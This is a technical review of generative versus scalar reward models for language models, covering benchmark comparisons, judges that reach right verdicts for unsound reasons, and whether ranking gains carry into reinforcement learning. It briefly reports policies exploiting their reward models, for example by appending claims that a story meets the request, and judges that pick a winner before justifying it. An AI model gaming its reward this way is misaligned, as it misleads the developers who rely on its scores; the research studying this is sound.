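*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on research reports written by AI agents, a kind of text that none of the judges had been specially trained to assess. Most reports were between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. The judges picked the best of two to four reports on the same question, and when there were three or four, they also ranked them all. The team grouped reports whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, to keep the judges from simply favouring longer ones.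 The best generative judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 78.9, compared with 63.8 for the best scalar model. Language models also judged better when they compared reports than when they scored them one at a time, which fits the suspicion that reading responses together matters.

A gap of 15 points is large, but the judges differed in size as well as type. The leading generative judges were large general-purpose systems, such as a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, while the scalar models had 70 billion at most. A small generative judge, Prometheus-7B, averaged only 36.4, far below most of the scalar models. The labels also came from AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which scored the reports against detailed criteria, and human reviewers removed cases in which they completely disagreed. The result is good evidence that a large language model judges long reports better than the available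 scalar models do. It leaves largely open whether a scalar model of the same size, trained on reports, would do as well.

### What reasoning and extra computation add

Written reasoning seems to help most when a question has a right answer that the judge can work out. On RM-Bench, for example, the scores that Wang and colleagues list in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* allow a comparison between a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 and the scalar Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B:

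| RM-Bench accuracy (%) | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 71.8 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 94.3 |
| RM-R1 32B (generative, with reasoning) | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 |

RM-R1 leads by more than 32 points in mathematics but by only 2.4 in chat. This makes sense, because a judge that can solve a math problem can check the responses against its own solution, but it can't calculate which of two jokes is funnier. The two models also differ in base model and training data, however. This version of RM-R1 started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so some of its lead in mathematics probably comes from that earlier training.

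Comparing versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning removes some of these differences. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written explanations. Extended reasoning raised accuracy by 1.6 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but lowered it by 1.5 for GPT-5 and 0.3 for Qwen3-4B. This suggests that a good judge gains little from thinking longer about everyday preferences. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of removing reasoning entirely, because all the versions write some analysis before their verdict.

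A generative model can also judge the same pair several times and take a vote. This wouldn't help a scalar model, which gives the same score every time. The gains from voting have been modest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compiles scores in which a vote over 32 judgements raised the 8B version of J1 from 59.2 to 61.9 on pairs with a correct answer, but only from 60.3 to 60.6 on pairs that recorded human preferences. The 70B version gained less than a point on both. Voting over 32 judgements takes 32 times the compute, and if the model consistently misjudges a pair, the extra judgements mostly repeat the mistake.

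Larger models might be a better use of the extra computation. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues compared generative and scalar reward models on seven sets of preference pairs and concluded that generative models make better use of size. The average for RM-R1, a generative model, rose from 57.6% at 7 billion parameters to 70.4% at 32 billion. Among scalar models, an 8B Skywork model averaged 68.7% and a 70B model from another team averaged 71.8%. The figures could also reflect where each model started. The 7B language model behind their smallest judges scored 52.1% before any training as a judge, which left plenty of room to improve. The two scalar models also came from different teams and datasets, so the small difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

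### Scalar models with better data

Scalar models are still in use, and one with 8 billion parameters ranked first when Malik and colleagues published results for RewardBench 2. The table compares it with three of the generative judges in the same ranking.

| RewardBench 2 | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (scalar) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
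| LMUnit 72B (generative) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (generative) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (generative) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

"Focus" tests whether a judge detects when an answer strays from the question. "Ties" uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a good judge should rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. The scalar model's lead comes largely from focus, safety and instructions, while Gemini is 12 points ahead of it in mathematics, so the average depends a good deal on which skills a benchmark includes. The table shows that a scalar model could compete with much larger judges of its time, but these judges are no longer current, so it doesn't show which would lead today.

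Skywork-Reward-V2 uses an ordinary linear layer and the Bradley-Terry loss, and its strength comes from its data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and trained on the 26 million that passed their checks. They began with a small set that human annotators verified, using search engines for factual claims and running code where necessary. They trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data. Several language models then labelled these new pairs by vote, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. After eight rounds, an automatic stage extended the process to the remaining millions of pairs. Generative judges therefore helped to produce the labels from which the scalar model learned. A developer can use slow, careful judgement once, when preparing the data, and then use a small,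 fast model during training.

The smallest model in the series, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 across seven benchmarks, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 70.4. The 8B model at the top of the RewardBench 2 table averaged 85.8, and Liu and colleagues report that it beat every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks.

Several papers that describe generative models as the new state of the art leave Skywork-Reward-V2 out of their comparisons. Two examples from late 2026 are *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a judge called STEP-GRM, and *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Both teams trained a generative judge from Qwen3-8B, so the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built from the same model is a useful comparison.

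| Built from Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM (generative) | 87.2 | 75.7 |
| RightDiff (generative) | 86.1 | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 |

The scalar model leads by more than 6 points on both benchmarks, but it also had over 200 times as much preference data as the two generative judges, which drew on a pool of about 109,000 pairs. The comparison therefore shows that a difference in data can outweigh the difference between scalar and generative models, not that scalar models are better by design. With equal data, *GRAM* found that generative models did better on RewardBench. A generative model can also catch up by being larger. A 30-billion-parameter one in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reached 87.1 on RM-Bench after training on a single dataset with human explanations.

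Even on one benchmark, which kind of reward model scores higher can depend on how researchers run the test. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues report 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a generative judge, and 76.5 for the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, by Wang and colleagues, reports the opposite order, with 71.2 for Gemini and 80.7 for INF-ORM. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each generative judge and kept the better result, which could explain part of Gemini's higher score. It can't explain why the scalar model's score changed, so the two teams must have differed in something else as well. GPT-5 scored highest in Wang and colleagues' comparison, with 83.4, less than 3 points above INF-ORM.

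Skywork-Reward-V2 may also be less reliable than its benchmark scores suggest. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten scalar models on prompts rewritten to reduce the chance of overlap with the models' training data. For every two models, the study selected the ten pairs of responses on which the models' scores differed most, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better. Claude agreed with the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 on only 24.9% of its pairs, the lowest rate of the ten models. An older, larger Skywork model had the highest rate, 91.6%.

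The score of 24.9% measures how often the model was right in extreme disagreements, not how often it is right on ordinary prompts. Claude was the only referee, and when two models prefer different responses it can agree with only one of them, so the average over the ten models is about 50%. Still, developers should be cautious about both rankings when the same model is at the top of one and the bottom of the other. All ten models were scalar, so the result doesn't favour generative ones. On current evidence, a generative model is more likely than a scalar one to transfer when data and base model are equal, and to judge correctly the problems that it can work through. A scalar model with enough good data can match or beat it on most standard tests, using much less compute per judgement.

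### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The remaining argument for generative models is that people can read their judgements. A score of 4.47 doesn't show a developer what went wrong, whereas a written critique may reveal that the judge gave a response credit for using bullet points. The critique is useful only if it helps indicate whether the verdict can be trusted, which several teams tested in 2026.

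One example in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is a request for advertisements for something called Tips, saying that playing your game in advance relieves stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Response A left out the name and went over 100 characters. Response B included the name and kept to the limit, but left out the idea of playing in advance. A human expert preferred B, as did two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, and it had checked the length and noticed the missing name. o3-mini gave none of the four. It cited B's emoji and clear labels, and it credited B for the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the advertisements' length, so the same reasoning would have favored B even if the heading had been false.

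Wang and colleagues measured how well judges' reasons match human ones. GPT-5 split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points, each judge listed its five most important reasons, and another language model matched the two lists. Each reason could count for only one point, so a judge couldn't score well with one vague remark that covered everything. The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human points. o3-mini was close to o3 in overall accuracy but recovered almost 50% fewer points.

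Lai and colleagues found a similar pair of judges, with nearly the same accuracy but different rates of unsound reasoning. Reward Reasoning Model, with 32 billion parameters, chose the right response in 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, and Qwen3-14B did so in 74.1%. Among these correct verdicts, the reasons were unsound in 59.0% of cases for Reward Reasoning Model and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

When there are only two possible verdicts, a judge can be expected to get some right without good reason. A judge that correctly judges half of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest would be right 75% of the time, about as often as these models are on HelpSteer3, and a third of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses. Instead of guessing at random, a real judge may rely on length, formatting or a confident tone, which often go along with quality in the training data but may not elsewhere.

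The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on who decides what counts as a sound reason. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues report unsound reasons in 12.4% of correct verdicts, while Wang and colleagues, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report 26.1%. Wang and colleagues compared critiques with the points that humans had made. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro both to write the reference explanations and to check other models' reasons against them. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of any model they tested, 5.6%, but that rate partly measures its agreement with itself. Critiques are also harder to check without a human critique for comparison. On 49 critiques that Wang and colleagues had labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% of the time when it compared the main points with a human critique, and 73% of the time without one.

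In Lai and colleagues' results, extended reasoning cut the share of unsound reasons from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 and from 44.8% to 34.9% for Qwen3-4B. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 24.9% to 29.5%, even though its verdicts became slightly more accurate.

Training can make the problem worse. Three teams compared judges before reinforcement learning, after training that rewarded only the verdict, and after training that also rewarded the reasons. Their measures differ, so figures can't be compared across the rows below, but higher is better in every row.

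| On HelpSteer3 (%) | Before | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points recovered (Wang and colleagues, *Outcome Accuracy*) | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Correct verdicts with sound reasons, 14B (Lai and colleagues) | 60.0 | 53.1 | 70.8 |
| Correct verdicts with sound reasons, 8B (Lai and colleagues) | 54.2 | 55.4 | 65.4 |
| Correct judgements on single criteria (Chen and colleagues, STEP-GRM) | 58.6 | 54.3 | 65.8 |

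In three of the four rows, rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. STEP-GRM's verdict accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9% over the same training, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the decline. Lai and colleagues' 8B model is the exception, which suggests that the decline is common but not inevitable.

Wang and colleagues found that the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% before training to 62.0% after training on verdicts alone. The model often seems to have picked a winner and then written praise for it. When a simpler cue leads to the same verdict, checking details takes more work and brings no extra reward, so training does not encourage the model to keep checking.

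In one of the three methods for rewarding reasons, Wang and colleagues score the model's reasons and set the reward to that score if the verdict is right and to 0 if it is wrong. The score depends on how many of the human's points the model finds and how early in its list they appear. Suppose the human made four points, and the model's list matches three of them in positions 1, 2 and 4. The share of listed points that match, counted up to each of those positions, is 1, 1 and 3/4. The sum, 2.75, is divided by the four human points to give a score of 0.69. If the same three matches came in positions 3, 4 and 5, the shares would be 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and the score would be 0.36. When the team rewarded the reasons without the verdict, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

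Lai and colleagues give the judge a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a checking model finds that its explanation captures the main points of a reference explanation. In STEP-GRM, the judge writes a list of criteria and marks each one as a win for either response or a tie. A separate model compares the responses on one criterion at a time, without being shown the overall verdict, and the judge earns a reward for agreeing with it. A judge that picks response A first and then awards it every criterion loses reward wherever the separate model prefers B or finds a tie.

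In *RIGHTDIFF*, by Chen and colleagues, the judge first lists the concrete differences between the responses and separates those that matter, such as a factual error, from those that usually don't, such as length. It then writes its criteria. To create examples for the judge to imitate, they had a language model write criteria from the list of differences without seeing the responses, so that it couldn't tailor the criteria to favor a particular response.

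Better reasons also made verdicts more accurate, though the gain varied. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, rewarding the reasons raised the 30B model's score on JudgeBench from 75.7 to 82.0. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues' 14B model improved only from 75.5% to 76.3%, and STEP-GRM from 74.9% to 76.7%. JudgeBench's questions have correct answers, so a judge can gain more there by really checking the responses.

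None of these experiments shows that scalar models judge for better reasons. A scalar model may rely just as heavily on length or formatting, but it produces no text that would show this. A sound critique also doesn't prove that a generative judge reached its verdict that way, since a model can settle on a verdict first and then find a good argument for it. Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, the term usually means that a model hides its real aims during training, which their experiments don't measure.

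The written reasons provide a second measurement, which can distinguish judges with nearly the same accuracy. Reward Reasoning Model and Qwen3-14B were less than a point apart on HelpSteer3, but when Lai and colleagues used each as the reward model in otherwise identical training, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving and the one trained with Reward Reasoning Model got worse.

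## How much of the ranking advantage survives in reinforcement learning?

Lai and colleagues found that policies trained with two judges of nearly equal accuracy differed in quality, but both judges were generative. Testing whether generative reward models keep their ranking advantage over discriminative ones in reinforcement learning requires training policies with both kinds. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this in *RRC*, and their result is the main evidence that the advantage mostly disappears.

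### The comparison in *RRC*

The team built a discriminative and a generative reward model from each of two Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. All four reward models learned from the same set of about 40,500 preference pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The main generative models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The ranking tests used the 3B models, and the generative one did significantly better on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

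Each reward model was then used to train a policy with GRPO, with eight responses per prompt. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had first been trained to imitate 6,000 example answers. Reinforcement learning used 7,500 examples, mostly open-ended chatbot requests. The discriminative model's score served directly as the reward. For the generative model, the reward was the preference-token probability that a response was better than the policy's greedy answer.

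The table below gives results for policies that reason before answering, although the reward models were given only the final answers. AlpacaEval2 and Arena-Hard v2 scores are win rates. WildBench uses requests from real users, and a judge scores each answer by itself. The questions in MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) and MATH-500 (mathematics) have correct answers.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
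|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| 3B discriminative | 30.5 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 42.6 |
| 3B generative | 31.4 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| 8B discriminative | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| 8B generative | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |

At 3B, the policy trained with the generative reward model scored higher on all five benchmarks, but by less than a point on three. At 8B, it led by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval2 and trailed on WildBench, MMLU-Redux and MATH-500. *RRC* concluded that the ranking advantage "largely diminishes" in reinforcement learning.

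Whether these differences are small depends on what they are compared with. On AlpacaEval2, the 3B discriminative model improved the policy by 3.1 points and the generative one by 4.0, or 29% more. At 8B the improvements were 5.8 and 8.4, a difference of 45%. But moving from a 3B to an 8B discriminative model added 2.7 points, three times as much as switching to a generative model at 3B. The team also tried SimPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a reward model. It scored 31.2, nearly the same as the policy trained with the 3B generative model.

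### How much of the difference could be chance?

AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts. If each counted as a win or a loss, a win rate near 31% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of prompts alone, so a lead of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. Training adds more variation, because a second run would sample different responses and produce a somewhat different policy. *RRC* reports neither repeated runs nor error bars, so the size of that variation is unknown.

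One result suggests that variation between training runs may not be negligible. The team queried the 3B generative model several times about each response and averaged the probabilities. Averaging should give a steadier estimate of the same reward, yet the policy scored 30.1 on AlpacaEval2, compared with 31.4 without averaging, and 48.2 on MMLU-Redux, compared with 52.4. Averaging may have done some unidentified harm, but it is at least as likely that two similar training runs can differ by a point or more.

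Further comparisons add a little evidence. The team also trained policies that answer without reasoning first, and repeated the 3B experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy. Each difference below is the generative model's result minus the discriminative model's.

| Policy and reward model size | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with reasoning, 3B | +0.9 | +0.8 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
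| Llama without reasoning, 3B | +0.8 | −0.4 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Llama with reasoning, 8B | +2.6 | +0.4 | −1.5 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| Llama without reasoning, 8B | +2.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen with reasoning, 3B | +3.1 | +0.4 | +1.7 | −1.8 | +2.0 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 3B | +1.3 | −0.2 | +1.8 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Average | +1.8 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The generative model leads in 21 of the 30 comparisons, by an average of 0.6 points. Its lead is most consistent on AlpacaEval2, where it wins all six comparisons. These six aren't independent, since they share test prompts and reward models of only two sizes, but six out of six would be surprising if the two kinds of reward model were equal.

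Oddly, the Llama policies trained with the 8B generative reward model did better on AlpacaEval2 than those trained with the 3B one, but worse on WildBench, MMLU-Redux and MATH-500, whether or not they reasoned before answering. On MATH-500, the reasoning policy scored 41.2 with the 8B model and 44.8 with the 3B one. With only one 8B generative model, it's impossible to tell whether larger generative reward models tend to have this effect or whether this one did by chance.

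### What the design favours

Only the generative models learned from the annotators' written explanations, a sentence or two for each choice. Wang and colleagues describe this as a controlled comparison, since the labels are the same, and a discriminative model has no obvious way to use a written explanation. But the experiment can't separate the effect of a generative output from the effect of the extra human input. Both the ranking lead and the small lead in reinforcement learning may be partly due to the explanations.

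The choice of checkpoints also matters. The team saved each policy every 100 training steps and kept the version that scored best on 500 validation prompts under the AlpacaEval2 procedure, with GPT-4o's answers as the baseline. This treats both kinds of reward model alike, but it selects for success on AlpacaEval2. It can also hide a decline late in training. If the policy trained with one reward model had become much worse after step 500 and the other had not, the final table might show no difference.

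GPT-5 then judged the head-to-head chat tests. A pairwise generative reward model does much the same job, reading two answers and choosing the better one. Both might therefore favor a certain layout or tone more than people do. The scores are consistent with this, since the generative reward's lead is clearest on AlpacaEval2 and close to zero on the two benchmarks with right answers. But the mix of training prompts could also explain the pattern. Most were open-ended, so a better reward model had more opportunity to improve chat than mathematics. AlpacaEval2 also corrects its scores for length, which removes the best-known bias of such judges.

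The written reasoning doesn't seem to have made much difference to the policies. The team also trained policies with a generative reward model that gave its verdict without reasoning. Across the same 30 comparisons, its average lead over the discriminative model was again 0.6 points. It did better than the reasoning version with the Llama policies and worse with Qwen. If written reasoning had been the main cause of the lost advantage, removing it should have restored more of that advantage.

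### How large was the advantage on chat?

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset that *RRC* used. The NVIDIA team trained both discriminative and generative reward models on all of it, and their RM-Bench results show where the generative model was better and so had an advantage that could be lost in reinforcement learning.

| RM-Bench accuracy (%) | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
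|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 |
| Generative | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 82.7 |

The generative model's entire lead came from mathematics and code, while the two models were level on chat. This isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds, because the models had different starting points. The discriminative one was trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team tried the same starting model for the generative version without success, then switched to a 49-billion-parameter model already trained to reason. Still, RM-R1's lead over an older scalar model was also far larger in mathematics than in chat.

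JudgeBench has no chat category. If the reward models in *RRC* had similar strengths, much of their ranking lead was in subjects that the open-ended training prompts seldom covered. That part of the lead would have been absent on most of the training prompts from the start, rather than lost during reinforcement learning. Measuring the ranking lead on pairs of responses to the training prompts would show how much this matters.

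The NVIDIA team didn't use its generative models for reinforcement learning, because a single judgement took more than 100 times as much computation as a discriminative score. In *RRC*, the difference over a whole training run was much smaller. Training took 8.2 hours with an 8B discriminative reward model and 10.5 hours, or 28% longer, with an 8B generative one. The policy trained with the generative model scored 2.6 points higher on AlpacaEval2. The *RRC* team ran eight copies of the judge in parallel and let judging overlap with updates to the policy.

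### *GRAM*, where better ranking did carry over

*RRC* cites two earlier papers as also having found that generative models rank much better than discriminative ones but are only marginally better as a source of reward. One is *GRAM*, which has the same first author. But *GRAM* reports a rather different result, that generative models generally outperformed discriminative ones in PPO training.

The experiment used 8B reward models from *GRAM*'s ranking tests. The policy started as Llama-3.1-8B without Meta's instruction training. The team first taught it to follow instructions using part of Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 examples, and then trained it by PPO on another part. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length.

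| Reward model | Accuracy on familiar data | RewardBench accuracy | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | – | – | 3.08 |
| Discriminative, also trained to generate text | 72.7 | 77.4 | 4.13 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 5.80 |
| Generative, with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 7.94 |
| Generative, with fixed token embeddings | 65.4 | 82.6 | 7.82 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 11.12 |

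The policy's win rate rises with RewardBench accuracy, apart from a near-tie between the third and fourth reward models. The correlation is 0.96, though it is based on only five reward models. Accuracy on familiar data barely predicts win rate here. The discriminative model was the most accurate of the five on that test but produced the weakest policy. A policy in training writes answers that the reward model has never seen, so it makes sense that accuracy on unfamiliar data would be the better guide.

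However, the table is weak evidence about the two kinds of reward model, because only one of the five models is discriminative and most of the rise in win rate occurs among the generative ones. The fairest comparison of the two kinds is between the discriminative model and the plain generative one, whose policies won 4.13% and 5.80% of comparisons respectively. This gap of 1.7 points is close to the average AlpacaEval2 gap of 1.8 points in *RRC*. With win rates this low, the 1.7-point gap could be due to chance, assuming the evaluation used the standard 805 prompts.

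The two papers therefore found similar gaps but described them in opposite ways. In *GRAM*, the starting policy was weak and the discriminative reward improved it by only 1.05 points, so the generative reward's 2.72-point gain looked like a large success. In *RRC*, the policy started at 27.4 and the discriminative reward had already added several points, so the generative reward's extra 0.9 points looked marginal. *GRAM* also had less of a ranking advantage to carry over, because the discriminative model in its PPO test was the strongest of its kind on RewardBench, only 2.6 points behind the plain generative one.

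*GRAM* shows fairly convincingly that a generative model's improvements in ranking can carry over to the policy. GRAM scored 5.1 points higher than the plain generative model on RewardBench, and its policy's win rate was nearly twice as high. The loss that *RRC* describes is not a general property of preference-token probabilities.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why improvements carried over so well in *GRAM*. Its model gave verdicts without reasoning, and averaging over both answer orders cancelled the position bias that random placement leaves in each reward in *RRC*. Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO is more stable when the reward measures how much better an answer is than a reference, rather than quality alone. They did not test this by giving the discriminative model a reference too, which would only have required subtracting the reference's score from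 the answer's.

### Reward Reasoning Model has no discriminative baseline

The other paper that *RRC* cites in support is *Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025). Its training experiments do not compare the two kinds of reward model, so they can't show that an advantage was lost.

The reinforcement learning experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter policy that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Training used GRPO on questions from a web collection, without their answers. The policy wrote eight responses to each question, and each response was compared with four others chosen at random from the same group. The 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model judged these 32 comparisons, and Elo ratings calculated from the wins and losses served as rewards. The policy's accuracy rose steadily on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and on GPQA, a set of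 difficult science questions.

This is good evidence that a generative judge can train a policy without access to correct answers. The questions have right answers, though, and the judge was much larger than the policy and good at reasoning, so it was well equipped to notice mistakes. The rewards also came from match results instead of token probabilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about the kind of reward that *RRC* found inadequate.

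Guo and colleagues compared their model with a discriminative one at choosing the best of 32 finished answers, a task that involves no training. On knowledge, mathematics and science questions, the answers chosen by their 32B Reward Reasoning Model were right 77.4% of the time on average, against 55.8% for the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. They report no policy trained with the scalar model, so their results don't show how much of this lead of more than 20 points would survive in reinforcement learning.

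A further experiment used DPO, with three generative judges labelling 80,000 pairs of responses for another 7B policy.

| Judge that labelled the pairs | RewardBench | Policy's Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 51.9 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 7B | 82.2 | 53.8 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 91.2 | 55.4 |

The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of roughly two to three points, so the three trained policies are hard to tell apart. The two Reward Reasoning Models differ by nine points in RewardBench accuracy, but their policies differ by only 1.6 points on Arena-Hard. DPO uses only the label, so the verdicts didn't have to be converted into numbers. The conversion to a numerical reward therefore can't be the only reason why better ranking sometimes fails to produce a better policy.

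### Industrial comparisons

ByteDance tested a pairwise generative reward at a larger scale. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) used about 262,000 human-labelled pairs to train a model to say, without reasoning, "yes" or "no" when asked whether one response is better than another. During PPO, the model compared each new response with a fixed anchor response to the same prompt, and the reward averaged its scores for the two orders, as in *GRAM*.

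The generative model ranked responses more accurately than a discriminative one, both on the company's own data (69.5% against 65.8%) and on prompts from outside it (74.4% against 70.9%). The two were about equal on RewardBench. These figures come from a smaller base model. The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with each approach. The generative approach scored 52.3 against 50.9 on internal tests. It also led on six of eight public benchmarks, with an average lead of 1.1 points. Its largest gains were 4.0 points on KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules, and 3.0 on GPQA. It scored 1.5 points lower on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

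A lead of one to one and a half points on a policy of this size is worth having, but several other changes could have produced it. Only the generative approach had anchor responses, and its value model (PPO's reward-predicting network) could read them. Xu and colleagues varied both features with a smaller policy:

- When the anchor was a single answer sampled from the starting policy, the overall score was 39.2. It rose to 41.7 when a scalar reward model picked the anchor as the best of 30 answers.
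- Hiding the anchor from the value model lowered five of six ability scores by between 2.3 and 3.1 points.

Each of these choices changed the results by more than the 1.4-point gap between the two approaches on the internal tests. The anchors could also have helped a discriminative model. The paper's equations include a discriminative version, in which the reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the response beats the anchor. Training a policy with that reward would have shown how much of the gain came from the generative model, but the paper reports no such policy.

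*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, compares a generative reward model with a scalar one in creative writing. The generative model writes principles for judging the particular piece, critiques two responses and scores each from 0 to 10. During training, one randomly chosen response from each group serves as the reference for the others. A response that beats the reference gets an advantage of 1, and any other gets −1. A policy trained this way from Qwen3-32B-Base improved more consistently than one trained with a scalar reward model and GRPO, and it showed fewer signs of exploiting its reward model.

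The usual complaint about scalar rewards in this field, as Jia and colleagues describe it, is that policies learn to append long explanations of how well a story meets the user's request, even when it doesn't. A judge that works through a critique before scoring might be harder to fool in this way. But the comparison changes both the reward model and the training algorithm, and the team tracked the two policies using scores from another reward model. It shows that the combination worked better for writing, but not which of the two changes was responsible.

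### Does the same loss happen with discriminative models?

Judging whether an advantage has been lost requires some idea of how much improvement it should have brought. Ranking accuracy and win rate measure different things, and a one-point gain in the first doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in the second. In *GRAM*'s table, each additional point on RewardBench was associated with about 0.9 more points of win rate, but Malik and colleagues found that reward models up to 19 points apart on RewardBench 2 trained about equally good policies. It is therefore unclear whether the 1.8 points that generative rewards added on AlpacaEval2 in *RRC* are less than one should expect.

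The NVIDIA experiments show that ranking performance can be a poor predictor of training results even when every reward model is discriminative. *HelpSteer3-Preference* trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with three scalar reward models using RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt.

| Scalar reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena-Hard score |
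|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 62.4 |
| Trained on HelpSteer3's English data | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| Trained on HelpSteer3's multilingual data | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an older model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

The multilingual model had the highest RM-Bench score but produced the weakest policy. That policy scored 11 points below the one trained with the older reward model, which the multilingual model had beaten on both ranking tests. Each policy was trained on prompts from its own reward model's training data, so the prompts may explain some of the gap. But the gap is several times larger than any difference between generative and discriminative rewards in *RRC*, and it arose without any conversion of written verdicts into numbers.

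A lead in ranking therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy, whether the reward model is generative or discriminative. In *RRC*, the remaining benefit was small and appeared reliably only on AlpacaEval2. In *GRAM*, ranking improvements among generative models carried over to the policy with no visible loss. The ByteDance and Alibaba results favour generative rewards but can't isolate their effect. None of these experiments shows that generative models lose more of their advantage than a discriminative model with the same lead would.

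## How can a model that ranks perfectly be a poor teacher?

One reason better ranking can fail to produce a better policy applies to every kind of reward model. PPO, GRPO and RLOO are all policy-gradient methods, which estimate what small change to the policy's parameters would raise the average reward fastest and then make it. That estimate depends on the size of each reward, but ranking accuracy only measures whether the rewards are in the right order.

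### The same order with different spacing

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt and two reward models score them. Both models put the four in the right order, so both are 100% accurate on the six possible pairs.

| Response | Model 1 reward | Model 1 advantage in GRPO | Model 2 reward | Model 2 advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.66 |
| Second worst | 1 | −0.45 | 0.1 | −0.58 |
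| Second best | 2 | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.50 |
| Best | 3 | 1.34 | 3 | 1.73 |

Training with model 1 makes the second-best response more probable, but training with model 2 makes it less probable, because model 2's high reward for the best response pulls the group mean up to 0.825, above all the other rewards. Training with model 2 also discourages the second-best response almost as strongly as the worst one.

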